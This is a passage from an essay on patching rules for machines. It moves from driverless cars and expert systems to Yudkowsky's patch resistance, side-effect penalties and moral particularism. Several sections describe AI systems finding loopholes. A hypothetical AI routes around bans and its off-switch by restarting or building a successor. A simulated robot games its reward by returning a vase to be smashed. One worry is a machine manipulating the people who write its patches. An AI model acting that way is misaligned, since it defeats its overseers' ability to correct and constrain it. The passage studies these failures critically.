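Programmers have tried to set priorities between rules automatically. *Conflict resolution*, a page of student notes on rule-based programs, lists the usual methods. One is specificity, which picks the rule with the most specific conditions, so a rule for things with wings that swim beats a rule for things with wings. This works for a guide dog on an ordinary street, because every dog in a harness is also a dog, but not for a guide dog on a motorway. The guide-dog patch also applies on other roads and the motorway patch also applies to other animals, so neither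 is a special case of the other.

Another method is recency, which favours the rule that matches the newest facts. The University of Texas at Austin's *Conflict Resolution* explains that OPS-5, a language for writing rule-based programs, works partly in this way. If the car has been on the motorway for an hour and has just detected the harness, recency would favour the guide-dog patch and the car would stop. That is probably the right result, but the reason the car should stop is unrelated to the order in which it registered the two facts. If the car had detected the harness on a slip road just before joining the motorway, recency could favour the other patch.

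So the designer has to set some priorities by hand, and these can go wrong too. One engineer may rank patch A above patch B, another B above C, and a third C above A. Each ranking might be sensible for the case the engineer had in mind, but if all three patches apply at once, the rankings don't determine which one to follow. Priorities between pairs also can't account for two weak reasons that together outweigh a strong one. Neither a wet road nor a car close behind might be reason enough to brake gently for a guide dog, but the two together might be. The designer can write another exception for wet roads with a car close behind, but then has to rank that one as well.

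### Waymo's school-bus fixes

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why, and is an unusually clear account of an interaction problem in a deployed system.

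Waymo had designed its cars to stop for school buses and to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. This caused no known trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of its way. Both requirements were reasonable and neither had changed, but the change to prediction brought them into conflict.

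Waymo's fix in effect gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. It is unclear from the filing whether the software contains anything like written rules, and much of it probably consists of learned models, but learned parts can conflict too. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025 and decided in December to file a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations resulting from the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

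Waymo believed that its recent fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although Texas authorities had asked it to, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But The Washington Times reported that by 20 November the Austin school district had alleged 19 violations, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since installing it took twelve days. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times and whether it had a suitable fix. The district later provided seven buses for Waymo to test its cars with, and an official said that another two or three violations followed.

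The violation that investigators have described in most detail happened on 12 January 2026, well after the update. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. Nobody was hurt.

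The November fix could not have prevented this failure. It prioritised staying stopped for a school bus with active signals over not blocking traffic, but this time a person had told the car that there was no such bus. The two failures would have looked the same to an onlooker, who would have seen a car stop for a bus and then drive past it. A company that patches the visible behaviour can easily treat them as one problem.

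The violations continued. The NTSB opened an investigation into another one, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of driverless cars, concluded in the newsletter post *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations NHTSA knew of had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

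NHTSA's review has not established that the fix failed. The agency still has to work out what caused the later violations, and if most of them resembled the one in January, the fix may have done what Waymo designed it to do. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation. Even on the most favourable reading, Waymo needed about six months and more than one attempt to get its cars to follow a rule that appears in every American driving manual.

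### XCON and the cost of maintaining rules

The best-documented example of what happens to a very long list of rules is a program later called XCON. In the late 1970s, customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) ordered computers as a set of parts, and the orders often included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the program to check each order, add missing parts and work out where everything should go in the cabinets.

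XCON was an *expert system*, a program that applies if-then rules taken from specialists. Its designers had the same trouble as the designer of the dog rule. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history based largely on McDermott's papers, explains that specialists could easily describe typical cases but often did not think of the exceptions until they saw the program make a mistake. Before DEC used XCON in manufacturing, six experts examined its output for 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. When they found errors, the developers changed the rules and reran the orders.

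That did not complete the work. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a DEC employee, gives the number of rules at delivery, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the number seven years later.

| Date | Rules in XCON | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 (demonstration) | about 250 | KubeDojo |
| 1980 (delivery to DEC) | about 750 | Polit |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo |
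| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

By 1987 about half of XCON's rules, some 3,100, were changing every year. Soloway and colleagues reported that the system performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. By then DEC had developed a new rule language, RIME, and was rewriting the whole system in it to make maintenance easier. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and recalled that DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over XCON's maintenance.

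In principle, 6,200 rules make about 19 million pairs that could interact. Nobody checked every pair or needed to, because McDermott had organised the rules by subtask, and a change to one subtask mostly didn't affect the others. A designer of driving rules can similarly keep the rules for motorways apart from those for car parks, though the groups will sometimes overlap, as when a guide dog is on a motorway.

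XCON is stronger evidence that patching can be expensive than that it doesn't work, since the program did useful work for years. Many of the rule changes must also have come from DEC's changing products, because every new part needed its own rules, whereas the kinds of animals found on roads rarely change. Still, XCON's developers never reached a point where they could stop changing the rules. A driverless car company is in a similar position because it keeps changing the software around the rules, and the school-bus case shows that this can be enough to break them.

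A list may also keep growing because rules are the wrong form for what the designer wants to express. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in the Arbital entry *Patch resistance*. When a burglar alarm goes off, there is usually a burglar. But an earthquake also sets off the alarm, so if there has been an earthquake, there probably isn't a burglar. Early AI researchers tried to capture such reasoning in logics with rules that could be overridden, and in Yudkowsky's view they ended up with endless special cases.

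A causal model needs no exceptions here. Suppose that burglars come on one night in 1,000 and earthquakes on one night in 10,000, and that either always sets off the alarm. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglar is about 91%. Once someone reports an earthquake, the earthquake fully explains the alarm, and the probability of a burglar falls back to 0.1%. Both answers follow from the same few numbers. To cover a passing lorry that shakes the house, someone would only have to add its frequency. Yudkowsky is harsh on those logics, some of which are used in areas such as legal reasoning. But the example suggests that a designer adding a fifteenth exception should ask whether the exceptions all follow from something simpler.

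### Search

The dog, the school bus and the car aren't trying to get around anyone's rules, but Yudkowsky's main worry is about a system that looks for the best way to achieve a goal. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, he argues that when a patch removes the option such a system had chosen but leaves the goal in place, the system will tend to move to the most similar option that the patch doesn't cover.

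His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out their rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers more options and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI gives humans heroin. It then plans to give them cocaine. When the programmers ban every drug on the official list, it looks for a new drug that isn't on it. When they ban drugs in general, it plans to pay humans to administer them.

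Suppose heroin scores 100 for happiness, cocaine 99 and jokes 10. If a penalty lowers heroin's score to 0, cocaine becomes the best option. In general, the AI picks whichever option scores highest on its goal *U*. If the programmers dislike that option, they add a penalty *P*, and the AI then maximises *U* + *P*. But the features that gave the banned option its high score still add just as much to *U*, so options that share those features without triggering *P* will be near the top. If the AI hasn't yet found such an option, the patch may appear to work until the AI becomes capable enough to find one.

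Yudkowsky gives three preconditions for a system to keep finding close substitutes for what its programmers ban. First, the system must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search that can land on a close substitute. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the substitutes. A programmer who bans the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that no other square is almost the same, but a chemist who bans one drug can't check every molecule. Third, the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't have to keep patching a chess program's definition of a win.

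He calls a problem *patch-resistant* if simple fixes tend to make it reappear somewhere else. He attributes this both to the difficulty of stating what people value and to the usefulness of some intermediate aims for almost any goal. For instance, an AI can usually achieve more if it stays switched on. If programmers penalise it for disabling its off switch, it might arrange to restart after being switched off, or build a second system to carry on its work.

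These examples are thought experiments, but a real case comes from a wargame. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat won a national tournament, in which players built imaginary warships under a long set of rules, with a fleet he had designed using his program Eurisko. The rules required each fleet to keep part of its tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko found that warships could serve as the tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones from the rear. The rules allowed this, but players had done so only in desperation.

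The organisers then changed the rules so that ships could no longer swap places so quickly. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet. Lenat won again in 1982.

All three preconditions held. Eurisko was searching for designs that would win, there were far too many designs to list, and the rules did not include the organisers' idea of a sensible fleet. But this is only one case, and Lenat steered the search and weeded out bad ideas. He credited the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. A clever human player might have found some of the same loopholes, and Yudkowsky cites people who obey the letter of a law while evading its purpose as an example of the same pattern.

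Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments. He agreed that adding penalties to an explicit goal "looks totally doomed", but took this as an argument against building systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal. If people can't explicitly define what they want, he argued, they will have to build some other kind of system, and he expected that reasonable people would mostly work on such designs.

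Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed about what advanced AI systems will be like. Christiano was interested in systems that choose actions a human overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky expected that such a system, once its details were filled in, would turn out to maximise something over a rich space of options. He offered to change the article to state that the problem arises from maximising in a rich domain where nobody can specify values exactly. They therefore agreed about when the problem occurs but disagreed about how often anyone will build a system that has it. Developers who train a language model against one known failure face a related question, because it isn't obvious in advance whether the model will learn to avoid only that failure or everything like it.

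The example car doesn't meet the preconditions. It can only continue, brake or swerve, and a designer can check all three. If it drives on when it meets a cat, that is because no rule applied, not because it searched for a way around the rules. Real cars come a little closer to meeting them, because their software compares many possible paths. If a planner minimises journey time and a patch forbids passing within a metre of a dog, the car may well pass at 1.01 metres. But the range of paths is narrow and engineers can inspect them, so coverage and interaction remain the bigger problems for a driving rule.

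Yudkowsky recommends replacing the list of forbidden options with a list of permitted ones, so that anything nobody has considered is off limits. This suits a system that can safely wait for approval, but a car in traffic usually can't.

### Ripple-down rules

People who maintain rule-based systems have found a way to make patching much easier. Paul Compton, an Australian computer scientist, had worked on GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests for a laboratory in Sydney. In *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990), he and Bob Jansen reported that raising the share of acceptable interpretations from 96% to 99.7% had roughly doubled the size of the rule base. They also noticed that experts justify a conclusion for the case at hand, usually by saying why it is better than some alternative, and rarely explain how they reached it.

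*Ripple-down rules* use this habit. The system stores each rule with the case that prompted it, which Compton called the cornerstone case. When the system gets a new case wrong, the expert supplies the right answer, and the software shows how the new case differs from the cornerstone case of the rule that gave the wrong answer. The expert picks one or more of these differences as the condition for an exception, which the software attaches to that rule. The exception applies only where the rule would otherwise have given the answer.

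For the car, the original rule might be "If a dog is in the road, brake", with a dog on a quiet street as its cornerstone case. Later, a car brakes for a dog on a motorway and a lorry hits it. The software lists the differences between the two cases: the road was a motorway, the car was going faster, and a lorry was close behind. If the designer picks the lorry, the exception becomes "unless a vehicle is close behind". The car still brakes in the original case, because no vehicle was close behind. The exception also can't affect how the car responds to cats, because it is attached to the rule for dogs.

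This solves much of the interaction problem. The designer no longer has to compare each new exception with every other one or give it a priority, because its place in the structure determines when it applies. However, the designer has to repeat any exception that applies under several rules. The reason for not braking hard in front of a lorry holds for cats and foxes too, but the designer has to add it under each of those rules, probably after another crash.

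The method has worked well in medical laboratories, where doctors want a comment on what a set of test results means. In the early 1990s, pathologists at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used it to build a system called PEIRS, which grew to about 2,000 rules at roughly three minutes per rule. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton et al., 2006) reports that one laboratory using a commercial version added more than 16,000 rules over 29 months, while the system interpreted about six million cases. The pathologists wrote these rules, over 500 a month, alongside their normal work, whereas DEC needed a trained team to maintain far fewer.

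These figures show that the laboratory found the system worth using and that adding rules did not become unmanageable. They come from a record of use, not a controlled comparison with another method, and some of the paper's authors worked for the company that sold the software. Interpreting test results is also easier than driving in some respects, because each case arrives as an orderly set of measurements, whereas a driving system must first detect the people and objects around it.

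Coverage remains a problem, because the expert still has to choose which difference matters. If the expert picks "motorway" instead of "a vehicle is close behind", the exception fits the crash equally well, but the car won't brake hard for a dog on an empty motorway. A single case isn't enough to tell which choice is right, but several exceptions together might be, and researchers have proposed having a system infer the general restriction behind them.

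Each exception also comes only after the system has given a wrong answer. In a laboratory, a pathologist can correct a wrong comment before the doctor reads it, but a car's designer usually learns of a mistake after the collision, unless someone has already tested the case in a simulator.

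## Replacing the list with a principle

The designer could look for a principle behind the verdicts already on the list instead of adding another exception. But the designer can't infer the dog rule's purpose from the rule alone, and adding the squirrel verdict doesn't identify it, because at least five principles fit both verdicts.

The table gives their verdicts on five other animals in situation A, where the car has room to stop.

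| Brake for | Cat | Deer | Fox | Pet rabbit | Stray dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals over 3 kg | brake | brake | brake | continue | brake |
| Pets | brake | continue | continue | brake | continue |
| Animals with richer experience than a squirrel | brake | brake | brake | unclear | brake |
| Animals whose death would distress people | brake | unclear | unclear | brake | brake |
| Animals that could seriously damage the car | continue | brake | continue | continue | brake |

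Some of these entries are guesses. Nobody knows how a rabbit's experience compares with a squirrel's, and a dead fox may distress a child in the back seat but not a farmer who has lost hens to foxes. Even so, for each of the five animals, at least two of the principles lead to different verdicts.

The designer can use these disagreements to choose between the principles. Deciding that the car should brake for the rabbit rules out the size and damage principles. If the designer also decides that it should not brake for the stray dog, only the principle about pets is left. Starting with the cat would have been less useful, since only the damage principle allows the car to hit it.

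This works only for principles the designer has thought of. The original instructions allow 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign "brake" or "continue" to the five new animals, but the table has only five rows. A single row can also stand for many principles. A squirrel weighs about half a kilogram and a medium-sized dog about 20 kg, so any threshold in between fits both verdicts, but the verdict for a 4 kg cat would be "brake" with a threshold of 3 kg and "continue" with a threshold of 6 kg. The same ambiguity affects numerical weights learned from verdicts and language models trained on examples.

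### Inferring a principle from patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested having the machine infer the principle behind its rules. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase, so its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the programmers keep adding patches until they reach black vases with cloisonné enamel. Under Armstrong's proposal, the robot would treat the patches as examples, infer what they were meant to prevent, and avoid breaking vases of any colour. He pointed out that even the first patch requires some generalising, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

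One reader thought that learning programs might do this anyway, because they tend to find simple patterns, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the pattern people want is the simpler one. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button, the simplest explanation is that the button press causes the reward, and the robot may learn to pursue button presses. In the car's case, size is much easier to detect than ownership, so a program that prefers simple patterns would probably use size even if the designer meant pets.

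Armstrong's patches are also all prohibitions. "Don't break anything", "don't move anything" and "stay out of rooms with ornaments" fit them as well as "don't break vases" does, and further prohibitions would never correct a robot that had learned one of these broader rules. The robot also needs examples of things it may break or move. The squirrel is this kind of example in the driving case, since the car can learn from it that some animals don't justify braking.

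*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a similar limit for language models that operate software tools. The researchers trained the models on examples of what not to do, but none of the versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a new task left this unclear.

Armstrong hoped that enough patches might let a machine infer quite different restrictions, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. He left open whether this is possible, and whether the machine might instead learn to manipulate the people writing the patches.

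### Learning from ethicists' verdicts

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a program that turns ethicists' judgments about particular cases into a principle, which they describe in *GenEth* (2014). The program uses *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) write in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that the method suits ethics because it needs few examples and produces rules that people can read and correct.

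In one of their subjects, assisted driving, the Andersons ask whether an automatic system should take control from a human driver. In their first case, there is an object ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicists judge that the system should leave the driver alone. They score both actions on three duties, with 1 for satisfying a duty and −1 for violating it.

| | Preventing a collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
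|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth stores the differences (0, 0, 2) as a positive example. Reversing the comparison gives (0, 0, −2), which is a negative example because taking control is not the better action here.

The program starts by setting the lowest acceptable difference for each duty to −2, the lowest possible value, so that the principle accepts any comparison. It then raises these bounds until the principle no longer accepts the negative example. Raising the bound for autonomy to −1 is enough. GenEth has now learned that one action is preferable to another if it is at most one point worse at respecting the driver's autonomy.

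In the next case, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicists want the system to take control. The differences are (0, 2, −2), so taking control fails the principle because of the −2 for autonomy. No single set of bounds fits both verdicts, so GenEth adds an alternative. An action is now preferable if it is at least one point better on lane-keeping, or at most one point worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy.

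GenEth can also detect that a feature is missing. In another of the Andersons' cases, a bale of hay is in the lane and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. The driver starts to brake, and the ethicists want the system to take over. Replacing the hay with a dog would leave the scores unchanged, because none of the duties in this example concerns animals. If the ethicists gave a different verdict for the dog, GenEth would have two cases with identical scores but opposite verdicts, and would prompt for a new feature or a finer scale to distinguish them. This is an advantage over a list of patches, although someone still has to think of entering the dog case.

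The Andersons tested the principles GenEth had learned for driving, search and rescue, medication reminders, and patients who refuse treatment. Five ethicists answered 28 questions each, and 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%, matched the program's. On every question, a majority gave the same answer as the program. But 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, so its principles were bound to match the judgments of the ethicists who had supplied those cases. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched the program's. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. Only two of the driving questions were new, and one of those was the earlier hay bale case with the vehicle behind removed. The test is better evidence that ethicists agree about such cases than that the principles work on new ones.

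The driving principle can contradict itself on a new case. Under one of its five clauses, an action is preferable if it is at least a point better at staying in lane, whatever else it does. Under another, an action is preferable if it is at least a point better at preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves into an empty lane to avoid a child, and the system could steer the car back. Steering back is better for staying in lane and leaving the driver alone is better for the child, so each action counts as preferable to the other. GenEth treats such actions as equally good. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few cases can't cover everything, and they expect more cases to refine it. One more case would probably fix this fault.

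The Andersons nevertheless write that a learned principle "ideally" ensures ethical behaviour even in unanticipated situations, and that they have observed this in their own projects. They make the claim in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which several researchers answer critics of machine ethics in turn.

The claim is more plausible for new combinations of familiar duties than for new considerations. An earlier program, MedEthEx, handled a type of medical dilemma in which three duties can combine in 18 ways. Anderson, Anderson and Armen report that it needed only four training cases to form a principle that covered the rest. That is efficient, but a person could also have written out all 18 verdicts. Even all 18 combinations would not prepare the program for a dilemma involving a fourth duty.

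### How principles fail

A principle can be based on the wrong property. Graff (2024) imagines a care robot for a forgetful patient who must not eat gluten. Its trainers use examples to teach it to step in when the patient tries to order bread, but it may learn to react to anything that looks like bread rather than to gluten. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, the robot would then needlessly stop the patient from buying it. A designer who wants to spare pet owners grief but writes "protect larger animals" makes the same kind of mistake, because the car will brake for a wild boar but not for a kitten.

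A principle may name the right property and still apply to more cases than the designer intended. Suppose the designer writes "Prevent animals from being killed on the road," meaning only animals in the car's path. The wording doesn't include that limit, so a car that followed it might pull across the road to block another driver who was about to hit a fox, or park across a lane that toads cross in spring. Adding "by this car" would solve that particular problem.

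Rewording helps less when two principles conflict. "Spare animals" and "Never add to the risk to people" both sound reasonable, but braking hard always carries some risk, so they conflict in almost every encounter. If the principle about people always takes priority, the car never brakes hard for an animal, and if the one about animals does, the car swerves in situation B, with a one-in-fifty chance of injuring someone. Most people would want something in between, which neither principle provides.

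Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the replies that Poulsen and colleagues collected, gives an example from nursing. A robot feeds a patient who is very weak but whose judgment is unaffected. The patient decides to stop eating, but the robot keeps feeding her. Although it feeds her safely and is doing its job well, it is arguably wronging her.

Adding "where it is safe to do so" avoids the collision only if someone has decided whether a 0.001 chance of injuring a person is safe. Words like "safe", "reasonable" and "appropriate" let people agree on a principle while disagreeing about cases. Graff considers a robot that must decide whether to alert a patient's family when the patient refuses medicine. The robot could be told to alert them only if they are "appropriately concerned" with the patient's health. But people show concern through their tone of voice, how often they visit and much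 else, so the robot would need further rules to recognise it.

### A principle of changing little

AI researchers have studied in detail the very broad principle of leaving the world mostly as it is. They work with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number its designers define. If the designers reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, it will break a vase in its way. They could penalise breaking vases, but then they would also need penalties for breaking lamps and windows and for hurting cats. The broader solution is to penalise any large change to the robot's surroundings.

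*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the robot's total reward as *r* − *βd*, where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and *β* sets how much such changes count. As an invented example, suppose that the robot loses 1 point by walking around the vase, that breaking something has *d* = 1, and that *β* = 10. Breaking the vase would avoid the 1-point loss but bring a 10-point penalty, so the robot walks around it. If the task is to make an omelette worth 50 points, breaking the eggs is still worthwhile, whereas a flat ban on irreversible changes would rule it out.

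The results depend heavily on the baseline. An obvious choice is the state of the world when the robot started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer and the robot only has to reach a certain square. Without a penalty, the robot mostly left the sushi alone. With the penalty, it took the sushi off the belt under two of the three measures of change they tried, because eating the sushi is irreversible. The principle was about the robot's own side effects, but the penalty also counted a change made by the customer.

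The designers can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. That fixes the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another simulation, the robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so leaving it intact counted as a change to be penalized.

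Another problem is how to measure change. If *d* depends only on whether the robot can restore the baseline, the robot gets the maximum penalty whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose *relative reachability*, the average loss in how easily the robot can reach each possible state of the world, compared with the baseline. Breaking more vases puts more states out of reach and so increases the penalty.

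They combined this measure with a baseline in which the robot does nothing for only its latest step, with an allowance for delayed effects. The combination avoided all three faults in their simulations. However, they chose *β* separately for each simulation by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that scored best on what the designer really wanted. The robot could not see this score, and a designer facing a new situation would not have it either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the range of useful values may be very small, so someone who lowers the weight step by step might go straight from a robot that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

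Comparing a system's effects with what would happen if it did nothing works particularly badly for driving. On a winding road, a car whose software does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that a system compared with that baseline would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, in the dog example, if "doing nothing" means keeping the same speed and course, the dog dies in the baseline, so killing it counts as no change. Under a measure that penalises every kind of change, the car would even be penalised for saving the dog.

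Even with a better baseline, designers would still have to decide which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. Some reactions produce oxygen and others produce poison, but the penalty depends only on mass, so the system may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Raising the penalty eventually shuts the plant down, and lowering it makes the poison more likely. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

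*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts as the system runs, and gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur, but designers still have to choose what the system scores. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning those weights from people. This seems sensible, but it brings back the question of what matters, and "change little" was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from answering that.

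### Whether morality can be codified

Better principles might avoid these faults. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the right principles exist, partly because they mean different things by "principle."

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare distinguished *general* principles from *universal* ones. A general principle is the opposite of a specific one, and generality comes in degrees. A universal principle applies to every case with certain features and doesn't refer to any individual. "Brake for animals" is both general and universal. "Brake for a brown dog under 20 kg on a dry road when no vehicle is within 30 metres" is universal but very specific. "Brake for KitKat" is not universal, because it refers to an individual. So a rule with fifteen exceptions can still be universal in Hare's sense. He ruled out treating two cases differently without being able to point to a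 difference in their features.

Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that people need both general and detailed principles. When they are short of time or information, they should follow fairly simple, general ones. When they can think carefully, they should consider cases in as much detail as necessary, both to choose the simple principles and to settle conflicts between them. Similarly, a designer with months to think could work out simple principles for a self-driving car to follow when it has two seconds to react.

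W. D. Ross doubted that careful thought would produce a formula for settling conflicts between duties. *The Right and the Good* (1930) lists several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping others and not harming them. Ross called them *prima facie* duties, meaning that each holds if other things are equal. Someone who has promised to meet a friend about something trivial should break the promise to help the victims of an accident, although the promise still counts for something. Ross thought people could be certain that each duty matters, but needed judgment to decide which one prevails in a particular case.

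The Andersons' work owes a lot to Ross. Their program JEREMY followed the single principle of producing the most pleasure, as Dyoub and colleagues explain. The Andersons responded to critics of that principle with W.D., which weighs several duties and is named after Ross's initials. With GenEth, they went beyond Ross by looking for a general way to settle conflicts between duties. Like him, they assumed that a duty counts in the same direction in every case.

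Jonathan Dancy rejects even that assumption. His view, *particularism*, is that moral thought doesn't depend on principles, because a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may be irrelevant or count against it in another. If you borrow a book from someone, you normally have a reason to return it to them. But if you learn that they stole it from a library, Dancy argues, you no longer have any reason to return it to them, not even one that is outweighed by a stronger reason.

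If he is right, adding up fixed scores for separate features can give wrong answers, and, as with kinds of driving situation, there are too many combinations to examine one by one. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) illustrates this with a salad bar where some ingredients, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, taste good separately but awful together. With thirty ingredients, someone imagining one salad per second would need about 34 years to find the best. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which still leaves room for machines that settle for good enough choices.

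Dancy's critics have attacked both his argument and its consequences. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that a principle can include the conditions under which a feature matters, such as "Return what you have borrowed, unless the lender stole it," so Dancy's book example doesn't show that there are no principles. Dancy can answer that the list of conditions may never end, which is the same problem the designer has with exceptions. Brad Hooker argues that it would be hard to trust people who thought a promise might give them no reason at all to keep it. The same worry applies to cars, since other road users need to predict what they will do.

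Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that if no pattern connects the features of cases with the right verdicts, it is unclear how anyone learns from a limited number of examples to use words like "right" in new cases. Dancy has suggested that artificial neural networks, programs that can learn to sort examples without anyone writing the rules, may help to explain this. But a network that succeeds on new cases must have learned some pattern, even if nobody can put it into words. The dispute then seems to be partly about whether a pattern that nobody can state counts as a principle.

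Graff argues that neither principles nor learning will give machines full moral competence. He draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who held that however carefully a moral code is written, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. This claim is weaker than Dancy's because it allows rules a useful role. In Graff's view, people also need *moral sensitivity*, a practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter and how. A written set of principles can mention only a limited number of kinds of feature, but some of what matters is unique, such as the history of a particular friendship. Graff thinks GenEth has the same limitation, and adds that people make most of the ethical judgments for it when they score the duties.

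Graff's argument against learning is much like the problem with the dog and the squirrel, since any set of examples can be continued in many ways. Following Wittgenstein, he thinks people tend to continue them in the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing. A machine shares neither, so a good record on past cases is weak evidence that it will treat new ones as people would. People make moral mistakes too, but Graff replies that others can explain the mistake to them and check whether they have understood, while programmers can only give a machine more rules or examples.

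That reply quickly became outdated, because anyone can now explain a mistake to a language model in words and ask for its reasons, although a good explanation doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it next time. In their reply to critics, the Andersons also deny that a machine needs feelings of its own to behave ethically. They think it has to recognise other people's feelings, and they point out that emotion often makes people behave worse.

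Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that artificial agents lack conscious experience and therefore differ from people in ways that matter for relationships and responsibility. On this view, some decisions should stay with people even if a machine would always reach the right verdict. This seems more relevant to a care robot than to a car braking for a fox.

Graff's argument is also strongest for decisions involving personal relationships. He thinks machines may be suitable for some impersonal decisions, such as dividing scarce medical resources among disaster victims, where many countries already use checklists or decision trees. But impersonal decisions can need sensitivity too. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly over innocent administrative errors. Graff attributes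 this partly to officials who relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to judge individual cases.

Driving falls in between. A car has no shared history with a fox, and a few features, such as size, distance and the traffic behind, are probably enough to decide what the car should do in most encounters. But in KitKat's death, the important feature was a woman crouching beside a wheel, which hardly any designer would have listed in advance. Graff accepts that even if driving calls for personal judgment and driverless cars sometimes make the wrong moral decision, society might still choose them because they could save many people who would otherwise die through human drivers' mistakes.

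## Setting weights by hand and fencing them with fixed limits

Weights can express the compromise that "Spare animals" and "Never add to the risk to people" leave out. The car picks the action with the lowest expected cost. If action *a* can lead to several outcomes *o*, each with a probability *P*(*o* | *a*) and a weight *w*(*o*), its cost is

*C*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *w*(*o*)

where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes.

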